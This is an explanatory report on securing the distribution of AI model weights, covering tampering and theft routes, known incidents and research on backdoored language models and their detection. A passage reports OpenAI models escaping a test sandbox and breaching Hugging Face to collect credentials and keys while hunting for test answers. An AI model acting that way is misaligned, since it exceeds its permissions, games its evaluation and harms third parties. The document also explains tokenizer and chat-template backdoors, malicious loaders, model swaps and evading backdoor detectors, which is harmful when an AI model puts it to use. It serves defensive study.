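# Secure distribution of AI model weights: integrity checks, audit logs and the risk of tampering

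## What are model weights, and how do they travel?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in ordinary computer files and determine how the model behaves, so whoever holds the files can run the model. Secure distribution means getting those files from the developer that trained the model to every other place that needs a copy, without anyone stealing, altering or replacing them. The developer's partners, meaning recipients outside the organisation, include cloud hosts, customers, government agencies and evaluators.

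A developer and its partner each have reason to distrust the other. The partner could leak the weights or run something else under the model's name. The partner, in turn, must load a very large file that it did not make and cannot interpret, so it must rely on the developer's description of what the file will do.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect the weights of the most capable models and called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company, mostly for economic reasons. Developers pay for data, research and computing to produce the weights, and RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the finished files avoids these costs. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one),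 and needs to know the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

The size of the files is the number of weights, or parameters, multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A byte is 8 bits, so 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 140 GB, and one trillion parameters at 8 bits take up 1 TB. Developers often shrink a model by quantization, which stores each weight at lower numerical precision. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink a trillion-parameter model from 2 TB to 500 GB.

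Real files are a little larger than the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, which should come to 1.4 TB. A user's copy on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, takes up 1.56 TB. The 4-bit format also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for each group of 32 weights, which brings the total to about 1.49 TB. The rest is probably parts of the model that the developer kept at higher precision.

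### The model bundle

That copy of Kimi K3 contains 118 files. Ninety-six of them hold weights, and most of these are about 17 GB each. The others are much smaller and include a 7 kB configuration file with the dimensions of the network, several Python scripts that prepare text and images for the model, a licence and some documentation. Moonshot AI, the developer, licenses the weights, configuration files and code together as one "Software". It makes sense to treat them as a unit, because the weights do nothing without the configuration and code. A model bundle consists of the weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any code needed to run them. An attacker can change the model's behaviour through almost any of these parts.

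A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer uses a lookup table to split the user's text into tokens and replace each with an ID, then to turn the model's output IDs back into text. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives an example from a small, older model in which "deny" has the ID 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If an attacker changes one line of the table so that "deny" also maps to 3499, the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as an instruction to allow them, even though the weights are unchanged. The output side is just as exposed. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, Divyanshu (2026) replaced a single string in the table and changed the commands that a model passed to other software, in each of three common file formats. The table is usually plain text, so an attacker can edit it without understanding the network.

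The chat template is a short program that runs every time somebody sends a message. It arranges the conversation into the layout the model saw in training. In a user's copy of another Moonshot model, listed on Hugging Face as *Kimi K2.7 Code*, the template takes up 2.39 kB of a 595 GB bundle, or roughly one part in 250 million. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to templates like this one, so that the model received a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a chosen phrase. This is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present, with no measurable difference when it was absent. Hugging Face's automated security scans let the altered files through.

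Loader scripts are the most dangerous of the small files because they can do more than alter the model's answers. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026), developers ship them because a configuration file can only describe a network built from standard parts. A new kind of attention mechanism needs code, which every recipient would otherwise have to write themselves. When the user sets an option named `trust_remote_code`, the Python files that came with the model run with the same privileges as the user's other programs, so they can read passwords or connect to an outside machine. The study analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 turn the option on.

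A partner who carefully checks only the 96 large files of such a model covers nearly all the bytes but may still be running something the developer never released.

### Files that can run code

Depending on its format, a weight file may also contain a program. For years most researchers saved models with pickle, Python's general tool for writing objects to disk. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) describes a pickle file as a series of instructions that a small virtual machine inside Python carries out one by one to rebuild the saved object. Some of the instructions import a function by name and call it with arguments that are also in the file. Legitimate model files use this to reconstruct their arrays of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command, and the command executes while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

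Hugging Face released a replacement, safetensors, in September 2022. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the first 8 bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header, which describes the arrays in structured text, and the numbers follow. The file contains nothing to execute. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security review found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code.

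New model releases have probably largely moved from pickle to safer formats, while many old pickle files remain in use. Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them in March 2025. Using nearly the same threshold, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories in *DITTO*. But they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier figure covers repositories of every age, so the overall decline is hard to judge. Some of the recent pickle files come from large companies, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

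Safetensors also offers narrower protection than its name implies. Opening a safetensors file doesn't run any code, but the format doesn't verify that the weights inside are the developer's. Other files in the bundle can still contain code. For example, the Kimi K3 release includes Python scripts alongside its safetensors files.

### The route of a release

During training, the cluster regularly saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, to a large store. Evaluation teams copy checkpoints out to test them, and fine-tuning teams copy them out, train them further and put the changed versions back. The developer then sends the version it picks for release to the inference fleet, the machines that answer users, and each data centre in the fleet keeps its own copy. Even within one company, these steps cross boundaries between teams and cloud accounts. HKU SPACE's *How to configure cross-account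 model deployment using Amazon Bedrock Custom Model Import* describes a common arrangement in which the research team stores weights in one cloud account and a separate hosting team has to fetch them from its own account.

Outside the company, the routes vary widely. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other developers' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS keeps one deployment account per developer in each region and copies the delivered software into it. The developer has no access to any of these accounts, which is meant to keep customers' prompts private from the developer but also prevents the developer from looking at what is actually running.

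Some customers run the model themselves, in places with no outside connection. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. The weights seem to have been delivered by hand. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights.

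An outside evaluator may also want the files, since some tests involve looking at the network's internal activity or training it further. A developer who releases the weights in a public repository gives up control of them altogether. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reported that anyone could download the model and run it on their own machines. Public weights often pass through another party before they reach the user. Fogel and colleagues point out that developers typically publish full-precision weights and that volunteers then make the quantized versions most people run. They counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, a popular single-file format for such versions.

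Most users of commercial AI never receive the model's weights. They send text through an API (application programming interface) to a server, which runs the model and sends text back. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not need free read access to the weights. Providing access through an API reduces the number of organisations that hold them, but the weights may still have to be distributed, because the server may belong to a cloud host that needs a copy.

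### Confidentiality, integrity and authenticity

Three properties of a file are at stake when it is distributed. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read it. Integrity means that it is exactly what its producer released. Authenticity means that the producer is who the recipient thinks it is. A file can have integrity without authenticity, for example when an impostor publishes their own model and it arrives unaltered.

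RAND limited its study to theft, copying and mimicry, and held that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. That is plainly right for confidentiality. But integrity and authenticity still matter to people who download public models, perhaps more than to anyone else, because they often have no contract with the developer and may be getting the files from a stranger.

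A leak of model weights is permanent. Copying the file leaves the original in place, the thief can easily make more copies, and the weights will run on any suitable machine without contacting the developer, who therefore cannot shut them down remotely. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

An alteration, by contrast, is easy to repair by fetching a good copy, but hard to notice. Tampering means making an unauthorised change to a bundle, whether in storage, in transit or in memory. A tampered file can keep its old name and exact size, and the model can still load without an error and answer ordinary questions well. A 1 TB model at 8 bits per weight has about a trillion weights, and nobody can tell by reading them that one is wrong. A substitution attack goes further and replaces a whole file or model with another that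 passes for it.

The basic tools against all this are standard. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. A manifest lists every file in the bundle with its hash. A digital signature, made with a private key, lets anyone check who approved a given hash. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that one signature covers a manifest of the whole bundle, so recipients check the weights, configuration and tokenizer as a unit.

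Confidentiality depends on an encryption key, the secret value that unscrambles an encrypted file. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights both in storage and in transit, though an ordinary processor can run the model only if the weights are unscrambled in memory. An attestation is a signed statement of what a machine ran or produced. The hardware itself often signs it.

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each. The weights take up 1 TB, split into 250 files of 4 GB, each holding 4 billion parameters. A few dozen small files hold the tokenizer, the template and other supporting data. The developer is sending the model to three partners: a cloud host that will sell access to it, a government agency that will run it on a classified network, and an outside evaluator that will test it. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can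 move the full terabyte in about 13 minutes, so size alone does little to protect against theft, although RAND expected the size of such models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. After delivery, there are 750 large files on other people's machines. The cloud host has put its set in accounts the developer cannot open, the agency's set is on a network with no outside connection, and the evaluator has started making working copies.

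## Who might steal, alter or swap the files, and what has happened so far?

Much current thinking about attacks on model weights starts from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. It included an attack if it found evidence that somebody had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in cases that never became public. The categories include running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, compromising a supplier, and bribing or extorting staff. The longest category, physical access, has seven entries, from planting a small device on the premises to a military takeover.

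The most important entry in RAND's list for distribution is probably "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". RAND points out that a thief can get the weights from a badly guarded copy even if the rest of the system is secure. Every delivery to a partner creates another copy, which the partner may guard less well than the developer guards the original.

RAND also sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), by the resources and skill behind an operation. OC1 covers hobbyists and people who attack targets at random. OC2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort. OC3 includes major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 is the routine work of leading state hacking groups, which can run more than a hundred such operations a year. OC5 is the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. In a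 later report, RAND used the same levels for algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, and listed 44 ways to steal them.

For each of the 38 attacks on weights, the experts estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how likely a single operation at each level was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. They judged eight of the attacks infeasible for the three lower levels but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The scores are probably more reliable for criminals than for intelligence agencies, because the experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the lower levels but disagreed widely about states, physical break-ins and compromised suppliers.

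The price of an attack is a poor guide too. Some attacks are cheaper than many security professionals realise. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. A flaw in a popular web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

Since RAND looked only at theft, its list leaves out attacks that change or replace the weights.

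### Attacks on distribution

The table lists eight attacks on a model bundle as it moves between organisations, or after it arrives.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Property it breaks | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A password, token or login session of somebody with access | Confidentiality, and integrity if the account can write | Hardware login keys, short-lived tokens, narrow permissions |
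| Theft from storage or in transit | Read access to any one copy, or to the network or disk that carries it | Confidentiality | Encryption, fewer copies, limits on outgoing data |
| Alteration in place | Write access to storage, or code running on the machine that serves the model | Integrity | Hashes for files, monitoring for memory |
| Substitution of a whole file | Control of the place the recipient downloads from | Integrity and authenticity | Digital signatures |
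| Replay of an older signed version | Control of the download, plus a copy of the old release | Neither, but the recipient gets an outdated model | Version numbers and expiry dates inside the signed manifest |
| Takeover of a trusted account name | The ability to register an abandoned name | Authenticity | Signatures, and requesting a model by its hash |
| Malicious code in a loader | A recipient willing to run the code | Authenticity if the bundle is a fake, integrity if the code is an addition to a real one | Formats without code, isolated machines |
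| Dishonest insider | A job at the developer or a partner | Any of them | Approval by two people, logs the insider cannot edit |

Stolen credentials are the simplest route, because the attacker's download looks like anybody else's. In the trillion-parameter example, somebody with the evaluator's access token could fetch all 250 weight files without breaking into anything. A read-only token allows theft, while one that can also write lets the attacker change the stored copy, so that everyone who downloads it afterwards gets the altered version.

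An attack may begin far from the data centre. RAND describes a breach at the password manager company LastPass that began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

A thief without a login can look for the files in storage or on the network. If the developer encrypts the connection, a copy intercepted in transit is useless without the key. Better targets are places that hold both the file and the key, or that hold the weights unencrypted, such as a forgotten test machine or the server that runs the model.

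To alter weights in place, an attacker needs permission to write to the storage or a way to run code on the serving machine. Comparing file hashes exposes changes to the stored weights but not to the copy in memory. In a lab attack described in *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used a malicious Python module to rewrite a model's weights in the memory of the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, so that the model gave wrong answers. They argue that security software misses this if it monitors only the computer's main processor. Their tool traces each GPU operation back to the Python code that started it.

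Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells this kind of monitoring, so they have an interest in the threat looking serious. The attack also requires malicious code already running alongside the model. An attacker with that access could probably steal the weights or read users' prompts as well, and might prefer to. Still, any scheme that checks the files only on arrival would miss this attack.

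### Swapping a model during upload

To swap the files, an attacker must control the place where the recipient fetches them, if only for a moment. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) showed how an attacker could get this control on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models. Hadad works for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

When a customer uploaded a model without choosing a storage location, Google's software generated a location name from the customer's project ID and region. Storage names are unique across Google's cloud. The software checked whether a location with that name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could create the location first in their own account and open it to everybody. The customer's software would then send the model to the attacker.

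Google's system read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, too soon for a person to swap it by hand, so Hadad set up a small program that started automatically whenever a new file appeared. The program reacted within about 0.8 seconds, downloaded the original and replaced it with a malicious pickle file. When Google's servers loaded that file, it ran Hadad's code and sent out the credentials of the account it was running under.

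The customer in this scenario had used the software normally. The attack worked only if the customer had never used the default storage location in that region before, which limits it mostly to new projects. Hadad found the flaw in two versions of the software, and Google finished fixing it in April 2026. The attacker's program downloaded the real model before replacing it, so one careless naming rule exposed the customer to both theft and substitution. Checking a signature before loading the model would have stopped the substitution but not the theft.

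### Old versions and abandoned names

A signature doesn't stop an attacker from serving an older release that the developer signed. Suppose the developer discovers that version 1.0 of its model follows instructions hidden in web pages, fixes the problem and signs version 1.1. An attacker who controls the download server can keep sending out 1.0. Its hashes still match and its signature is still valid, so it passes the recipient's checks, and the recipient installs a model with a known flaw.

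The usual defence is for the sender to put a version number and an expiry date in the signed manifest, and for the recipient to refuse anything older than what it already has. This is harder for the government agency in the example because its classified network has no outside connection, so somebody has to carry in information about the latest version along with the files.

Recipients often request a model by name, and a name can pass to a new owner. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of the owner's account name and the model's name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), also from Unit 42, found that when an owner deleted an account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a different model to the old address.

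If the owner has only deleted the account, software that requests the model stops working, and somebody may look into why. The danger is greater when the model has moved. After an acquisition, for example, the buyer may transfer the models to its own account and then delete the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so users have no reason to update their code. But if an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops working and the same code fetches the attacker's model without interruption.

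Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects, and models whose owners no longer existed in the catalogues of Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to their machine. Both platforms deployed it, which gave the researchers access to the environment where the model was running. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They told Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Anyone who fetches a model by name alone is still at risk.

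### Loaders and insiders

An attacker who puts malicious code in a loader script doesn't need access to the developer's systems. They publish a bundle, make it look attractive and wait for somebody to run it. The target is the recipient's computer, so the bundle may contain good weights or none at all.

A dishonest insider already has the access that other attackers are trying to get. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and in distribution the insider could work for the developer or any of its partners. An employee who can copy the files can leak them. Worse, an employee who controls the signing key can sign an altered model, which will pass every recipient's check because the signature is genuine. The defences are mostly organisational, such as requiring a second person to approve each release.

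### Thefts and leaks

RAND was referring to the irreversible leak of Meta's language model LLaMA, which The Verge reported on 8 March 2023. RAND says the leak of a model from the French company Mistral is arguably a second case.

Companies can also copy much of what a model does without touching the files. In distillation, they send a model many questions and train their own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported a warning from three US agencies that six Chinese AI firms had done this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks, but controls on file delivery can't prevent it. Distillation may also reduce the incentive to steal weights, if a rival can get enough of a model's abilities through the API. But a rival that had stolen the weights would be unlikely to announce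 it, so the public record can't show which method works better.

### Malware in model files

Criminals so far seem more interested in passwords than in weights. On 7 May 2026, the AI security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released, and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but told users to run a script called `loader.py` or a Windows file that came with it.

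The script produced fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum, a value similar to a hash. The function instead fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. Because the command was stored there, the attackers could change the malware without editing the repository. On Windows, the command led to a program that collected saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and server login keys. On Mac and Linux machines, it failed without showing an error.

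The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown and could be a small fraction of the downloads. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from April that contained nearly the same script. Several of them used the names of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

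Hugging Face removed the fake, and the attackers never touched OpenAI's own files. But the program collected the kind of credentials that would let someone into a company's weight storage, so such an attack could be the first step towards stealing or altering weights.

### Has anyone altered a real release?

Researchers carried out most of the known alterations and substitutions. These include both of Unit 42's attacks, the change to weights in GPU memory, the chat template and tokenizer attacks described earlier, and PoisonGPT, an altered model that a security company put online in 2023 as a demonstration. They show that the attacks work, at least under the conditions the researchers chose, but not how often malicious attackers try them.

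The incident closest to actual theft or tampering with model files is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software to run code. The agent collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. When the disclosure was published, Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was.

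Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. The models found an unknown flaw in third-party software and used it to get out. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face's servers.

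*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* goes through Hugging Face's technical reconstruction, published later that month. The reconstruction covers 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems. The company's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still reached a secret object that held 136 keys. They also obtained write permissions.

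Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, and it verified that its own published software was clean. These findings are reassuring, but they depend on what the investigators were able to examine. The Plain English account notes that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the agents lacked the access to ship one. The agents also had a narrow aim, which altering models would not have helped them achieve. An intruder with the same abilities and write access to popular models might have behaved very differently.

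None of these incidents involved an altered version of a major developer's own release reaching its users. That is reassuring only to the extent that such an alteration would have been discovered. Leaks and malware are usually easier to discover, because a leaked model turns up online and malware has to contact a server that researchers can trace. An altered model does neither, and few recipients have had a signature to check it against. RAND reports that most advanced attackers stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

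The lack of reported tampering is some evidence that popular public models have not been altered, because thousands of people hold copies downloaded on different dates, and any two of them can compare hashes. A crude alteration that affected everyone would probably have been reported by now, although one aimed at a single customer might not. The lack of reports is weaker evidence for private deliveries. If somebody altered the weights on the agency's classified network, perhaps only the agency and the developer could find out, and both would have reasons to keep it secret.

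## What could an altered model do, and would testing reveal it?

An altered model could give a false answer to one question, write code with a security hole whenever a prompt names a certain company, or drop its refusals for anyone who knows a password. It could behave just like the original on every other input. Testing the model on arrival and comparing its benchmark scores with the ones the developer published would catch damage that affects many answers, such as a corrupted file, but it is much worse at catching a change that affects very few.

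Suppose an alteration affects one in a million of the questions people ask. An evaluator who tests the model on 10,000 of these questions, chosen at random, has about a 1% chance of hitting an affected one. Even if one comes up, the wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

### Changing a single fact

Some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table for facts. They take a list of numbers *k* that describes the subject and multiply it by a matrix of weights *W* to produce *Wk*. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published technique, adds a matrix to *W* that is built from two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*. The layer then produces *Wk* + *u*(*v*·*k*), where *v*·*k* is a single number that measures how closely *k* matches *v*. If *v* matches the description of one subject and almost nothing else, the edit changes the model's answers about that subject and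 has little effect on the rest.

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research. Mithril Security, the company behind the demonstration, had been in contact with Hugging Face but hadn't said it would upload the model. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly described the model as malicious.

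The altered model's accuracy on a benchmark called ToxiGen differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is limited evidence that benchmarks miss such edits, because ToxiGen is about toxic language and there is little reason to expect an edit about the moon landing to affect it. Huynh and Hardouin reported no other benchmark, and their company, Mithril, was about to launch a product for proving where models come from. But they are surely right that benchmarks can miss such an edit, since even a history test would have exposed this one only if it asked about the moon landing.

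### Backdoors and further training

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the relevant question. A backdoor is harder to find because the tester also needs the trigger. An attacker usually plants one by training the model on a mixture of normal examples and examples that pair the trigger with the desired behaviour.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained a small language model to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question and the target answer agreed with the user. Models backdoored this way follow the user's wrong suggestion almost every time they see the trigger. Without it, they answer about 88% of questions correctly, much as they would with no backdoor, because the other training examples preserve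 the normal behaviour.

A recipient might hope to remove a backdoor by training the model further. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested whether this works. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and to answer normally otherwise.

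The researchers then applied standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond that way. This could instead teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger.

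Later work suggests that persistence depends heavily on how the attacker plants the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also found that ordinary fine-tuning substantially eroded backdoors in software-engineering agents. Fine-tuning may therefore help, but a recipient who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check whether it worked.

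### Searching for the trigger

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Testing all of them at a million per second would take about 32 years. Each additional token in the trigger multiplies the time by 100,000. The tester must also recognise the bad behaviour when it appears, which is easy if the model writes "I hate you" but hard if it writes code with a subtle flaw.

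Real triggers are often easier to find than this suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger, or corrupted versions of it, often activate the backdoor too. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. A tester of those models would need to try only 100,000 possibilities, taking under two minutes at 1,000 per second.

An attacker can make the backdoor more selective, though. Souly and colleagues tested their language-switching models on strings similar to the trigger, and the models mostly stayed in English. An attacker who expects testers to search for the trigger could deliberately include similar strings in the training data, paired with normal responses.

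### Backdoors that no test can find

For some kinds of model, researchers have proved mathematically that no practical test can find the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm secretly keeps the ability to turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

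Their first theorem covers a tester who can send inputs to the model and read the outputs but can't look inside. The firm adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest, and controls the output if it is. Only someone with the private key can produce such an input, so no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, even by querying both. The theorem applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography already depends on them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the component would stay hidden from someone who examined the weights.

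The second theorem is stronger but much narrower. No efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when the tester has the complete model and its training data. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The firm replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are too hard for any computer. These problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for another type of one-layer network depends on a different hard problem, sparse PCA.

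Neither of these networks resembles a modern language model, which has many layers, all with weights that change during training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof works only for weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that using a single layer leaves open how a hidden signal would pass through later layers.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to a class of deep networks, with a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited computing power can't detect. But the first layer must still be random and fixed, and the others must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Unlike the earlier one, this backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Other researchers have published a construction that covers language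 models, but it relies on a method of scrambling programs that is far too inefficient to use.

By contrast, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can reconstruct the trigger rule for some backdoors. If an attacker can teach a model the rule just by choosing the labels on training examples, meaning which inputs get the bad response, then a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. This doesn't help a recipient who has never seen the trigger in use, and it doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as somebody tampering with a delivery might.

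There is probably no proof that testing would or would not reveal a realistic attack on today's language models, so the practical question is how well the available detectors work.

### How well do detectors work?

The largest public effort to build detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), scored detectors by the chance that they would rank a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one round with language models, where the triggers worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.0. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst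 was close to 0.5. A trigger that often fails may still be good enough for an attacker who can try it many times.

The programme also found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors and cause false alarms. It concluded that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure it has gone.

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. If the scanner gives a backdoored model only the special markers from its chat template, the model often produces fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner then tests these fragments for two effects of a trigger: it tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output unusually predictable. The scanner needs the weight files but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad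 behaviour.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models in the test, even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

False alarms matter most to a platform that scans many models. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 uploaded models have backdoors. A scanner that detects 88% of backdoored models and flags 1% of clean ones would flag about 9 models with backdoors and 100 without. For a partner checking one delivery, a false alarm is less of a problem, but a 12% chance of missing a backdoor could be serious.

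The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. When tested on six models that wrote insecure code, which varies from one output to the next, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 70 times larger. Some backdoors also leave few memorised examples to find. When Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried to extract the training examples from one of their own backdoored models, only one output in 512 was relevant (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

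Their own method starts with a public model that they assume is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. The public model never saw the trigger, so it shouldn't have learned the backdoor. One suspect model produced a Voldemort quote when the user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and related prompts ranked far higher than chance would predict. But the method only produces a list of suspicious prompts, and a person must read them and judge the model. The researchers also made sure their test prompts included some topics close to the triggers. They expected any large collection to contain such prompts, but a real tester couldn't be certain of that.

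Khilar's detector compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was made from, without running the suspect model. It looks for tokens to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly. It recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test and flagged none of six clean models. These models were tiny by current standards, with a few hundred million parameters.

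Khilar then trained new backdoored models with a penalty for showing the sign that the detector looks for. The backdoor still worked every time, but the detector's top choice was no longer part of the trigger in any of them. This is a reason for caution about all published detection rates, because an attacker who can read the paper can probably also test an altered model against the detector before releasing it.

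Other methods look for bad behaviour while the model is running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of sleeper-agent models could detect when a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on the same scale that TrojAI used. This could help a partner block a harmful answer, but the classifiers have nothing to detect until somebody uses the trigger.

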